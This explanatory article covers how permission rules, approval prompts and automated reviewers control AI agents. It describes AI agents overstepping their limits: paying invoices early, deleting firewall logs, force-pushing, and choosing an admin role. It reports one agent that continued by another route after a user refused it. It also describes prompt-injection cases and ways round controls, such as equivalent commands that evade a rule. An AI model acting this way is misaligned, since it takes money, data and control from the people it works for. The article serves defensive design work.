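# What people do when machines enforce permission rules on autonomous software agents

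## How permission rules are enforced on software agents

A software agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions to reach a goal someone gave it. It might run commands on a developer's computer, move records between databases or pay bills. Ordinary software does these things too, but it follows a sequence of steps that its programmers fixed beforehand. An agent chooses its steps while it works, partly based on what it reads, so nobody can list in advance everything it will try.

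Organisations put a second piece of software between the agent and the systems it acts on. This software checks each action the agent proposes against a policy, which is a set of written rules, and then allows the action, blocks it, or holds it for a person to decide. People disagree about how much work this leaves for humans, and which work. That disagreement is hard to follow without knowing at which points a person can step in, and the example of a single payment shows most of them.

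### One payment, from request to alert

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its suppliers. The agent reads an invoice for $4,800 and matches it to a purchase order. The model cannot move money itself, so to pay the invoice it produces a tool call, a structured request that names a function ("send payment") and gives the amount, the payee and the account. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) centers its review of the field on tool calls, because they turn a model's plans into effects outside the model.

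An agent's tool call must pass through an enforcement point, which is software outside the agent that can stop the call. Often this is a hook, code that the agent's framework runs before it runs the tool. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) lists working hooks in five frameworks, including the coding tools Cursor and Claude Code. In each, the call waits until the hook returns a decision. The enforcement point can be simple if a separate component makes the decision. *Mandato* (2026), a design for a proxy between agents and their tools, follows an older access-control pattern in which one component intercepts and holds the call while another looks up the policy and decides. If no decision comes back, the call stays blocked.

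The policy for the payment agent might consist of three standing rules, each of which settles in advance what happens to every action of a given kind:

- allow payments of up to $5,000 to suppliers on the approved list;
- ask a person about larger payments to those suppliers;
- deny payments to anyone else.

The $4,800 invoice falls under the allow rule, so the payment goes through. An invoice for $9,000 would have produced an approval prompt, which asks a person to allow or refuse that one action before it runs. *Mandato* holds such a call and shows the person the clause that triggered the prompt next to the call, so they can compare the payment with the limit. *Agent-Native Applications* (Luo and Leon-Garcia, 2026) adds a fourth outcome to the usual three, in which the enforcement point may alter a request, for instance by blacking out private data, and then let it through.

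An action can match more than one permission rule, so the order in which an agent checks the rules matters. Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, gives the order as deny, ask, allow. The first matching rule applies, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Docker's *Permissions* page gives the order for its agents as deny, allow, ask. An action that matches both an ask rule and an allow rule therefore needs a person's approval in Claude Code but can run without it under Docker's order. Someone who copied the logic of a rule set from Claude Code to Docker could remove approvals without noticing.

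The software writes every decision to a log. In *The Agent Access Model*, a paper from the network company Cloudflare, Silverlock says each record should name the task, the person on whose behalf the agent acted, the operation, the resource and the policy result, and should distinguish reading data from changing or deleting it. The control points have to produce this record because text that misleads the model can also distort the model's own account of what it did. *OpenAgentFlow* (2026) also links each decision to the rule and evidence behind it, which an auditor would need to reconstruct the decision.

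The last rule is the anomaly rule, which compares the payment with the agent's past behaviour. For example, an agent that rarely pays the same supplier twice in a week might send nine payments in one week, each a little under $5,000, to a supplier that joined the approved list that Monday. Every payment passes. The pattern raises an alert, but someone in finance reads it the next morning, after the money has gone.

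### Why the check sits outside the agent

An easier option is to write "never pay more than $5,000 without asking" into the agent's instructions. People do this, and such instructions influence what the agent attempts. But the model receives the instruction as text, just as it receives the invoices, emails and web pages it reads. Anyone who can put text in front of the agent can try to persuade it to ignore the limit, an attack known as prompt injection. The model can also break the instruction by mistake, without an attacker.

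Silverlock gives the example of a finance agent that compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary. One ledger entry contains planted text telling the agent to attach the full account history to a support case at the processor. The agent tries to do so, but the software that handles its tool calls refuses, because the policy closed the support route as soon as the task touched protected data. A separate network control would refuse a direct connection to the same destination. The example illustrates how the design can protect data even when planted text fools the model, but it does not test a running system, so it gives no success rate.

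Anthropic makes the same distinction in its own product, where the surrounding software enforces the rules and the prompt cannot change them. *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the agent cannot read or change the policy, and deferred calls are held where the agent cannot access them.

A check outside the agent still covers only the actions that pass through it. According to a guide from the University of Vermont, Claude Code reaches files through both its built-in file tools and the shell commands it runs, and a control on one path does not automatically cover the other. Rules that match the text of a command can also miss equivalent commands. Anthropic says a rule against commands that begin with "git push" does not catch "git -C . push", which does the same thing. The payment agent could get around a limit on its payment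 tool if it could also open the bank's website in a browser. *Mandato* addresses this problem by having the real tool servers accept connections only from the proxy.

### Why it runs again for every action

A login establishes who is making a request, a step engineers call authentication. Surapani and colleagues note that an agent can hold a valid credential and still lack the authority for a particular request. Confirming that a request comes from the payment agent does not establish whether the agent should make that payment.

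Checking each request on its merits is older than AI agents. NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (2023), draft guidance from the US standards institute, has systems weigh the requester's role, the state of the device, the sensitivity of the resource and the consistency of the user's behaviour at the time of access. Agents act faster and less predictably than human users. A company can usually review its employees' access rights every quarter without serious problems, but an agent's task may last only ten minutes and end long before the next review.

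Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, give two further reasons. First, permission for one step does not carry over to the next. An agent may be allowed to read a document but not to send it to an outside service. Second, an action can wait in a queue until its approval is no longer valid. For example, a company may approve a supplier on Monday, schedule a transfer for Thursday and remove the supplier from its approved list on Wednesday. A check made on Monday would let the transfer go through.

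Whether a request is allowed can also depend on what the agent has already done. In Silverlock's design, the support route was open when the task began and closed once the task had touched the processor's report. The same request would have been allowed a minute earlier, so a single check at the start could not enforce this rule.

### What fixed rules, automated reviewers and anomaly rules can judge

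A fixed rule checks specific parts of a request, such as the amount, payee, account and time, against written conditions. If the software keeps a running total, a rule can also cap the amount paid to one supplier each week. The same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer, so people can test the rule beforehand and explain its decisions afterwards. However, a fixed rule cannot judge what a payment is for, and it covers only the cases its writers anticipated, as they worded them.

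An automated reviewer is an AI model, separate from the agent, that judges an action before it runs. Claude Code has a mode in which a classifier reviews actions in place of the user. Such a reviewer can consider things that no field in the request contains, such as whether the payment serves the job the agent was doing. However, Ma, Hariri and colleagues (2026) object in *MetaPermit* that model-based judges can reach different verdicts on nearly identical tasks, and that planted text can steer the judge as well as the agent. Luo and Leon-Garcia consider such checks useful but probabilistic, and they expect reasoning by a language model to cost more and take longer than a fixed rule.

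An anomaly rule flags departures from the usual pattern across many actions, so nobody has to foresee the particular misuse. But it cannot distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones. For example, a burst of new suppliers could come from a new warehouse or from fraud. It also misses misuse that looks routine. Detection may come too late as well. Silverlock warns that controls tuned to human speed may still be sampling when an agent has already read a database table and sent it elsewhere. He concludes that preventive checks must sit directly in the path of the action.

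Most designs combine these methods. *OpenAgentFlow* applies explicit rules first, then uses a model for cases the rules don't settle, and keeps a final stage for actions that are still unresolved or require review. In *MetaPermit*, a model answers five set questions about each request, such as whether the user's own words justify the choice of payee, and a fixed rule turns the answers into allow or deny. In Ma and colleagues' own benchmark tests on two open-weight models, this method's decisions were 31% more consistent than those of a model that decided directly.

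Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents from OpenAI and Anthropic in May and June 2026 and found that the agents tended towards one of two extremes. Either the user had to answer frequent prompts, or an AI reviewer made the decisions and the user could see or adjust little of the process. The products were closed, so Michael and Roesner had to infer how permissions were enforced from the agents' behaviour.

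### Permission and authorisation

Permission is what an agent is technically able and allowed to do with a resource. Authorisation is what the responsible person meant it to do, and it may be a good deal narrower. (Engineers often use "authorisation" for the machine's decision itself. Zhou and Zhang's term "grant", for the part of a user's authority that the user delegates for a task, is closer to the sense intended here.)

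An agent overreaches when it goes beyond its task, which can happen without an attacker. The payment agent has permission to pay any approved supplier up to $5,000, and its manager asked it to pay this week's invoices. Suppose it finds that one supplier offers a discount for early settlement, and it pays next month's invoices as well. The rules allow every payment, because each is under the limit and goes to an approved supplier, but nobody intended the agent to empty the account three weeks early.

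In an example from Ma and colleagues, Alice asks her agent to refund Bob $1,500 that he overpaid. While looking up the transaction, the agent reads a note from Eve, who poses as Alice and tells it to send $1,500 to Eve. Both transfers use the same tool and are for the same amount. The agent has permission to make either one, but Alice authorised only the refund to Bob. A rule on the transfer tool can allow the refund and block the payment to Eve only if someone has already listed every legitimate payee.

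The gap also runs the other way. A rush order for $5,200 that the manager badly wants paid tonight meets the ask rule and waits for someone to wake up. Raising the limit to $6,000 solves that and gives any overreach another $1,000 per payment to work with. Rule writers can move this boundary about, but I<br>

n most cases they cannot close it, because the request does not contain what the manager had in mind.

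### The work that remains for people

People do some of the work before the agent runs. They write the rules, set limits on amounts, accounts and duration, and name an agent owner, who is responsible for the agent's purpose, access and results. Teaching slides from UT Austin reduce the setup to deciding what the agent can touch and when it must ask. In Silverlock's model, a person defines a template once for each type of task, and every run inherits the template's limits.

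While the agent runs, people answer approval prompts and make decisions that the machine escalates to them. They may also have to halt the agent. These tasks overlap with writing rules. For example, a prompt in Claude Code can offer the answer "Yes, and don't ask again". For a shell command, choosing this answer saves a rule that applies to later sessions in the same project, even if the developer only wanted to dismiss the prompt.

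A test can also show that an approval prompt works without showing that human oversight works. Luo and Leon-Garcia ran their prototype 50 times on each of three applications, using a script that approved every request for human review. These runs tested whether the software pauses when it should, but not how a person would respond.

Afterwards, people review alerts, audit the decision log, correct the rules and answer for any harm. In this case, they explain the nine payments to the bank and try to get the money back. Learning from the log takes care because, as Silverlock points out, an attacker can repeat a forbidden action until it looks routine, and a permission nobody has used for months may exist for a rare emergency.

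### Four views of where the effort should go

Few organisations have the staff to do all of this well. MeriTalk's *Agencies Urge AI Agent Access Limits, Weigh Human Oversight* (2026) reports that Ajay Phogat of US Customs and Border Protection told a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 that a human always has to be in the loop. FedScoop's *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* reports that Rudolf Rojas, who leads IT security work at the Department of Agriculture, called that "untenable" after staffing cuts. He would give agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously.

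There are four views on how to enforce permission rules on software agents. The first is that people should approve consequential actions themselves, since a person who knows the purpose of a payment can catch problems that no rule describes. The second is that an automated reviewer should judge routine actions and send people only the exceptions. The third is that people should put their effort into writing rules in advance. In *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, South (2025) expects users to face thousands of requests and approve them by reflex, and sees broader policies as a way to avoid asking them to consent to each tool. The fourth is that people should reduce the agent's access so that less depends on any single decision. This limits the blast radius, which is the most damage an agent could do before someone stops it.

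The views are partly compatible, since a company can keep a list of approved suppliers and still have a person sign off large payments. They differ on where additional human attention should go. That depends on which arrangement stops more harmful actions, how many harmless ones each blocks, and whether people can read alerts and act on them before the money has gone. It also depends on what happens to the workload and to the skills of people who seldom make the decision themselves, and on who is accountable when every rule worked as written and the payment still did harm.

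## The case for people approving consequential actions

Some actions are irreversible, and others are right or wrong for reasons that no rule covers. People who favour human approval conclude that someone with authority should decide whether an agent may take these actions. Few of them want a person to approve everything an agent does.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a scenario in which a company uses an agent to install software patches and lets it write anywhere in its devices' file systems. An insider asks the agent to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs. The agent applies the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both. A rule against deleting those logs would have stopped it, but someone would have had to anticipate the need for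 that rule. A person reading the request could have asked what deleting logs had to do with installing a patch.

The missing knowledge is often more ordinary. A finance manager may know that a supplier delivered broken parts on Tuesday and that the company plans to withhold payment until replacements arrive. But the supplier is still on the approved list, the invoice matches the purchase order, and the payment request contains nothing about the broken parts.

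The agencies want human approval for actions that are high-impact or hard to reverse. Their examples are system resets, data leaving the network and the deletion of critical records, according to the technology news site TechInformed. They would also quarantine any request to delete logs until a person approves it, which would have delayed the insider. Singapore's infocomm regulator, IMDA, similarly recommends human approval at significant checkpoints, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026).

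### The disagreement between two US officials

At the October 2026 conference in Washington, Ajay Phogat of Customs and Border Protection wanted a human always in the loop. MeriTalk reports that Rudolf Rojas of the Agriculture Department, citing staffing cuts and limited contract support, wanted the tools to do the work and report back to employees.

They may disagree less than it seems. Rojas objected to a person at every step, and Phogat, as quoted, did not ask for one. "In the loop" can mean several things. IMDA distinguishes four levels of involvement:

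- a person approves every action;
- the agent asks at significant steps, such as before any payment;
- the agent asks only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a set amount;
- the agent asks for nothing, and people observe it or audit it afterwards.

Rojas's proposal is closest to observing and auditing. Phogat's remark fits anything from approving every action to approving only large payments.

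IMDA, an official supporter of approval, also accepts Rojas's premise that continuous human oversight of all agent work becomes impractical at scale. The remaining dispute is whether a report afterwards is enough. It usually is for an edited file, but Phogat also wanted to keep personal and law enforcement information from leaving agency networks through AI use, and a report can't bring that information back once it has left.

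### Sorting actions into tiers

In the report on agent risks that accompanies the 2026 Singapore Consensus on AI safety research, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) say people cannot approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them. They recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

*AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes one way to choose which actions need a person's approval. An agent may take low-risk, reversible actions on its own. It may also take medium-risk actions without approval, but it notifies an operator. It must wait for explicit approval before taking high-risk or irreversible actions. AWS tells customers to write this classification as a policy that software applies before the agent can act, because a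 classification that exists only in a reference document can't block an action.

Each organisation has to do the sorting itself. For the payment agent, it might look like this:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | How far does it reach? | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look up a purchase order | There is nothing to undo | The company's own records | Act alone |
| Save a draft reply to a supplier | Yes | Nobody outside sees the draft | Act alone |
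| Postpone a payment by one day | Yes, until the original date passes | One supplier | Act and notify |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Yes, but payments may already have gone to the new account | Every later payment to that supplier | Wait for approval |
| Pay a $9,000 invoice | Rarely, once the money has left | An outside account | Wait for approval |
| Delete last year's payment log | Only from a backup | Auditors and investigators | Wait for approval |

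Reversibility isn't enough by itself, as the bank details example shows. Someone can retype the old account number in seconds, but by then three payments may have gone to a thief.

Some actions are hard to assign to a tier because actions of the same type can have very different consequences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which has nearly the same three tiers, classes sending an email as a recoverable action that needs only a notification. That seems right for a note confirming that an invoice arrived, but not for an email with the customer list attached, which the sender cannot take back. A company could split the category by recipient or attachment, but it would then have more rules to maintain.

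Tiers based on the type of action also miss harmful patterns of small actions, such as the nine payments just under the payment agent's limit. The Singapore framework is broader than Amazon's in this respect. As Bengio and colleagues describe it, IMDA wants approval for high-stakes decisions and irreversible actions, and also for outlier behaviour and any boundary the user has set.

Bengio and colleagues found that large platforms had independently arrived at similar designs. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, asks the user to confirm actions with real-world consequences. On sensitive sites such as email, it works only while the user watches, and it declines some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can ask for a simple confirmation or let a person change the details of the request. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each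 call. Editing allows a manager who sees $9,000 on a $900 invoice, for example, to correct the amount without making the agent start over.

### What an approver needs

An approver first needs to know what the action will do, which the request may not reveal. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. Planted text in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor. The auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks ordinary, so a person who sees only this request has no reason to refuse it.

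Their alternative prompt quotes the user's original restriction and names the exact file and recipient. A sentence above the buttons explains that the attachment was built from raw invoice rows, and the person can open the recorded events behind it to check. Hossain and colleagues tested the design on 80 volunteers, who made 960 decisions using one of four kinds of prompt. Comprehension accuracy was 57.1% with a short description of the action, 76.7% with the original instruction and a full log, and 81.7% with the new prompt. Most of the gain over the short description came from giving people the relevant facts, and the new prompt's further gain over the log could be chance in a study of this size.

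The approver also needs to know which task the action serves. AWS recommends that the request include the agent's reasoning, a description of the action, an assessment of its impact and the history so far. This can help, but planted text can distort the agent's reasoning too, so Hossain and colleagues take the facts in their prompt from a separate record of the agent's actions. The software also checks again if the details of the action change after review, because otherwise the agent could send a different payment from the one the person approved.

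In the same experiment, the median decision time roughly doubled, from 16.3 seconds with the short description to 33.2 seconds with the new prompt. At the slower speed, 100 prompts a day would occupy a person for about 55 minutes, and 1,000 would take more than nine hours. Rojas's staffing problem therefore depends heavily on how many actions reach a person. Real decisions can also take longer than the prepared scenarios the volunteers reviewed. A manager who has to ring a supplier to confirm new bank details will need much longer than half a minute.

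Finally, the approver must be able to say no. AWS recommends that an unanswered request go to a second reviewer or fall back to a safe default, which for a payment means leaving the money where it is. If the software paid after ten minutes without a reply, a payment could go through unreviewed while the approver was at lunch. The approver's position in the company also matters, because a junior clerk may have little real power to refuse payments if the sales director complains about every late one.

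### One action, a whole plan, or checkpoints along the way

A person who approves actions one at a time sees the exact payee and amount just before the money moves. But each request can look reasonable on its own, as the request to send report.csv did, and a long task can produce dozens of them.

A person can instead approve a plan. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes designs that replace step-by-step prompts with one decision over an abstract plan. The coding agent Devin asks for approval of its plan and later for a separate review of its code. Reading a plan is a good way to catch a misunderstood goal before the agent has done any work. But a plan to "pay this week's invoices" does not show that one invoice is forged, and the agent may discover things halfway through that nobody considered when approving the plan, so it makes sense for Devin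 to ask for a second review.

Checkpoints inside the task are a compromise. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat the placement of checkpoints as a problem of saving the user's time. They assume that once an agent makes a mistake, everything after it is wrong until someone corrects it. If the user has verified the work up to step *i*, the chance that it is still correct at step *j* is the product of the success rates of the steps in between:

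*p*(*i*+1) × *p*(*i*+2) × … × *p*(*j*)

An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time completes ten steps without a mistake about 35% of the time. For each possible checkpoint, the model adds up the time to check the work there and the expected time to find a mistake, correct it and redo the later steps. It then works backwards from the end of the task to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time.

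Zhou and colleagues tested these schedules with 48 participants, who supervised a simulated agent as it filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. Each participant tried both the checkpoints and a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time per task by 13.54%, from about 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Checkpoints saved about 29% of the time when the agent went wrong early and about 2% when it went wrong in the middle, but added 4.5% when it went wrong late.

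This is decent evidence against leaving all checking to the end, but the study did not compare checkpoints with approval of a plan or of single actions, so it does not show that checkpoints are better than either. The study also measured time lost to ordinary mistakes in tasks that the agent could redo. A schedule that minimises time might put the next checkpoint just after a large payment. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future systems should consider mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be. A person could then approve the payment agent's plan on Monday morning, check its matched invoices at noon and still approve any transfer above $5,000 separately.

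### What practitioners grant and refuse

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people who work with coding agents how they decide. They interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Of the 107 respondents, 98.1% said they were more likely to grant read-only access than other permissions, 82.2% were more likely to agree when the agent worked in an isolated environment, and 81.3% were more likely to agree when the request had clear limits. 61.7% would never give an agent access to sensitive data, 58.9% would never share email or other personal information, and 56.1% would never grant root access, which is full administrative control of a machine. 69.2% were less likely to allow deletion, but only 23.4% ruled it out.

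Asked what makes them look harder at a request, 76.6% of respondents mentioned requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% mentioned unexpected requests. These answers roughly match the tiers, which have reading at one end and deletion near the other. The tiers leave out whether a request fits the task the person gave the agent, but 67.3% of respondents were less likely to grant a request that did not fit. People are supposed to be better than a fixed rule at judging this.

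Many of the same people admitted to being careless. Only 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, while 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third of respondents, also 33.6%, said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee stopped caring after a run of similar requests, and another often approved without much thought when rushing to deliver something.

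All of these figures are self-reported. Salerno and colleagues did not watch anyone answer a prompt, and they think the share who have grown less careful is probably higher than 33.6%. They recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, so people with strong opinions about agents may be overrepresented. Some answers also seem inconsistent: 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, but fewer than half said they read requests carefully. The survey is better evidence of where practitioners think the limits should be than of how well they enforce them.

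One practitioner in the interviews also described refusing several requests from the coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking and continued by another route. The practitioner could not tell whether the new route respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues want tools to distinguish refusing one action from ruling out a whole approach. For example, forbidding an agent to read a password file leaves it free to look for the password somewhere else.

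### Fewer and better prompts

Critics of approval say that people who answer many prompts stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. According to a report that Salerno and colleagues cite, Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure doesn't prove inattention. But an attacker can exploit inattention. Bengio and colleagues point to work at Google DeepMind on possible attacks designed to wear approvers down or show them harmless-looking summaries.

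Supporters of approval mostly accept that the problem exists but attribute it to the number and quality of the prompts. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a remedy in which a person sees only the actions that no deny or allow rule covers. The practitioners' answers suggest that a team could start by writing deny rules for requests that nobody on the team would ever grant, such as root access, since prompts for these waste attention. Read-only access to ordinary files could go on the allow list.

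The remaining prompts can be easier to answer. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends presenting related requests together, so that five file changes produce one prompt instead of five. Batching can also reveal patterns, since nine payments to the same new supplier look stranger in one list than one at a time over a week. Salerno and colleagues propose that each prompt show whether the action is reversible and how to recover from it, with stronger warnings or a second confirmation where recovery is difficult. IMDA recommends monitoring the approvers too, including how often they override the agent and how quickly they respond. An approver who accepts 200 requests in a row at two seconds each has probably stopped reviewing them.

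Supporters agree less on what to do when people keep saying yes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* suggests that if users always approve a type of action, the software might stop asking about it. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approval as a preference, because it may come from habit, fatigue or a deadline. Bengio and colleagues suggest relaxing the requirement based on the agent's demonstrated performance, which is a sounder basis. For example, a company could check a sample of last month's approved payments against the invoices before letting similar ones through without approval, since relying only on the number of approvals would give the agent more freedom when approvers are tired.

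Cutting approval prompts also makes it more important to sort actions correctly. If someone mistakenly places changes to bank details in a tier that doesn't require approval, the finance manager never sees the request, however well the prompt is designed.

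## The case for automated review with people handling exceptions

An AI model isn't subject to approval fatigue, so supporters of automated review want a model to judge routine actions and a person to see only those the model can't settle. Anthropic has built such a reviewer, called auto mode, into Claude Code, and OpenAI has built one called Auto-review into its coding agent, Codex.

A model can also compare an action with the request behind it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case inside the company where someone asked the agent to set up read-only access to billing data. The agent chose a cloud role with full administrative control of the account, and auto mode stopped it because the role went far beyond the request. A rule against granting that role would also have stopped the agent, but it would have blocked an engineer who needed the role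 too.

Much of the case for automated review is that even a mediocre reviewer improves on what people do when permission prompts annoy them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) says that Codex users switch to a mode with no enforced limits, write rules that let too much through, or approve commands they don't understand. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts.

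Anthropic also reported a 97% approval rate for permission prompts. Like the earlier figure of 93%, this is weak evidence of inattention, since OpenAI's own reviewer approves about 99% of the requests it judges. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them. This suggests they think harder about a whole task than about one command, although they may reject many plans for reasons unrelated to safety.

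### How auto mode sorts actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post from March 2026, describes three tiers:

- **Safe tools and user rules.** Tools that can't change anything, such as file search, run at once. So do actions that match the user's own allow rules, though auto mode suspends rules broad enough to let almost any command skip review.
- **Edits inside the project.** The agent can change files in the project folder without review, because version control lets the developer inspect the changes later.
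- **The reviewer.** Most other actions go to a classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The user's deny and ask rules still apply before the classifier runs, so a developer can choose to review every command of a certain kind.

The classifier works in two stages. A fast filter, instructed to err towards blocking, gives a single yes-or-no answer on whether to block an action. If it flags the action, the model gets the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. Reasoning takes time and money, so Anthropic limits it to the actions the filter flags.

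The classifier has more than twenty default rules against actions such as destroying data, turning off logging or changing shared systems. It also has to determine what the user authorised. Anthropic deliberately made it conservative about this, so anything the agent chooses on its own counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In one incident at Anthropic, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster and tried to delete the job with the closest name. The classifier would block this, since the job might have belonged to someone else.

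### What the reviewer reads

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations because an agent can write a persuasive excuse for a bad action, such as that the user implicitly approved it earlier. It also removes tool results, since planted instructions usually arrive in files and web pages. A separate check scans those results before the agent reads them and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to take over the agent.

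Anthropic tested the classifier with other combinations of inputs. It did worse on cases of overreach when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest harmful actions but blocked actions the user had plainly asked for.

The drawback is that the classifier often can't tell where a detail came from. Suppose it reviewed the payment agent that paid next month's invoices early to get a discount. The agent could not sway it by arguing for the discount. But the classifier might see only the manager's message, "pay this week's invoices", and a payment of $3,200 to a familiar supplier. The due date, which shows that the agent exceeded its instructions, would be in an invoice that the classifier never receives.

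Anthropic has since filled some of these gaps with facts that don't depend on the agent's account. It says Claude Code now checks for unsaved work itself before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier.

Delegation makes consent harder to judge. When one agent gives a task to another, its instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything the second agent does can look authorised. The classifier therefore checks the task at the handover, when it can still compare the task with what the user wrote. It reviews the second agent's actions again before the first agent reads the results.

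### What happens after a refusal

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent is told of the refusal and instructed to look for a safer route, not to work around the block, so many exceptions never need a person's decision. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes a prototype closer to the original idea. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, had a small model approve about 90% of actions as routine and send sensitive ones to a person on Slack. He shelved the prototype when auto mode came out.

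Auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after it refuses three actions in a row or twenty in a session. The user can't change either limit. Anthropic intends the limits as a backstop against an agent that keeps trying to do something the user wouldn't want. Before either limit is reached, the software notifies the user of each refusal, and the user can approve the action for a retry.

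Returning refusals to the agent also makes the classifier's false alarms less disruptive. After a mistaken refusal, the agent usually has to retry only once, whereas stopping the session each time would make long tasks impractical.

In some unattended runs, nobody is there to answer a prompt. In March, Claude Code ended such runs when they reached the limit. Anthropic now says the agent keeps working, although the blocked action doesn't run. This prevents a few false alarms from ending an overnight run, but it also means that an agent that keeps trying blocked actions no longer has to stop.

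### The March 2026 error figures

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its employees' sessions, 52 real cases of overreach and 1,000 invented attempts to send data out.

| | Harmless real actions blocked | Real overreach missed | Invented data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage removed most false alarms but let more harmful actions through. At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, the system would mistakenly refuse about four of every 1,000 harmless actions.

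The 17% miss rate is much less certain. It amounts to about nine of the 52 cases, which is consistent with a true rate of roughly 9% to 30%. Anthropic also took these cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the set leaves out overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier has also changed since March, when it ran on the model Sonnet 4.6. The default is now Sonnet 5.

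In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tries to force-push, which overwrites the shared history of the code. The classifier identifies the force-push but counts the vague request as permission for it. It can also wrongly count the user's approval of a similar earlier action as permission. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

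This is a serious weakness in the view, because judging intent is the main thing a model is supposed to do better than a fixed rule. A manager who writes "sort out this supplier's account" may or may not want the agent to pay a disputed invoice. More reasoning can't always settle that, so sometimes someone has to ask the manager.

### How OpenAI's version differs

Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit a set part of the disk and run local commands. When it asks to do something outside those limits, such as connect to a blocked website, Auto-review has a second agent approve or refuse the request in place of the user. Trębacz and colleagues argue for giving this decision to a separate agent because the main agent is under pressure to finish its task and may treat a boundary as one more obstacle.

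A snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI illustrates how automated review can reduce interruptions. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and needed no review. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. The agent found a safer route in four of those seven cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times. The sandbox accounts for part of the low number of interruptions, because most actions never needed review.

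OpenAI gives its reviewer more context than Anthropic does. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer receives the agent's visible updates and relevant tool outputs, but not its hidden reasoning, and can look things up without changing anything. A reviewer with this context could find the due date on an invoice, but it would also read text written by the agent or an attacker. Anthropic's tests favoured giving the reviewer less context, though that result may not hold for a different reviewer.

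OpenAI's limits also differ slightly. Codex interrupts the agent if, within a single turn, the reviewer refuses three actions in a row or ten of the last 50 it reviewed. The user can then approve one refused action for one retry, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

In OpenAI's tests, Auto-review caught 90.3% of overreach cases. This doesn't show that it is better than Anthropic's classifier, because OpenAI used synthetic cases and Anthropic used real ones. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not guarantee security. It can be misled, and it doesn't review what the agent does inside the sandbox.

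### From an option to the default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as an opt-in research preview for the Team plan. That month, Anthropic called it a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks, but arguably a regression for anyone who carefully approved every action by hand. Anthropic made it generally available on 10 July.

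On 7 August, Anthropic announced that new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August. People who had already set a different default could keep it. Anthropic cited several tests, including one in which auto mode stopped far more dangerous commands than paid human testers did. On 22 October, it said that new sessions in most Claude apps on those plans would use automated review by default from the following week.

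From version 2.1.283, Claude Code starts interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code in auto mode on every plan and provider, according to Anthropic. There are exceptions, such as organisations that use its configuration for US health-privacy rules. Anthropic also says that, since 6 November, Claude Code prompts the user or refuses an action if the server can't check it for some users who turn off telemetry, the usage data that the program sends to Anthropic. Previously, it fell back on a built-in classifier.

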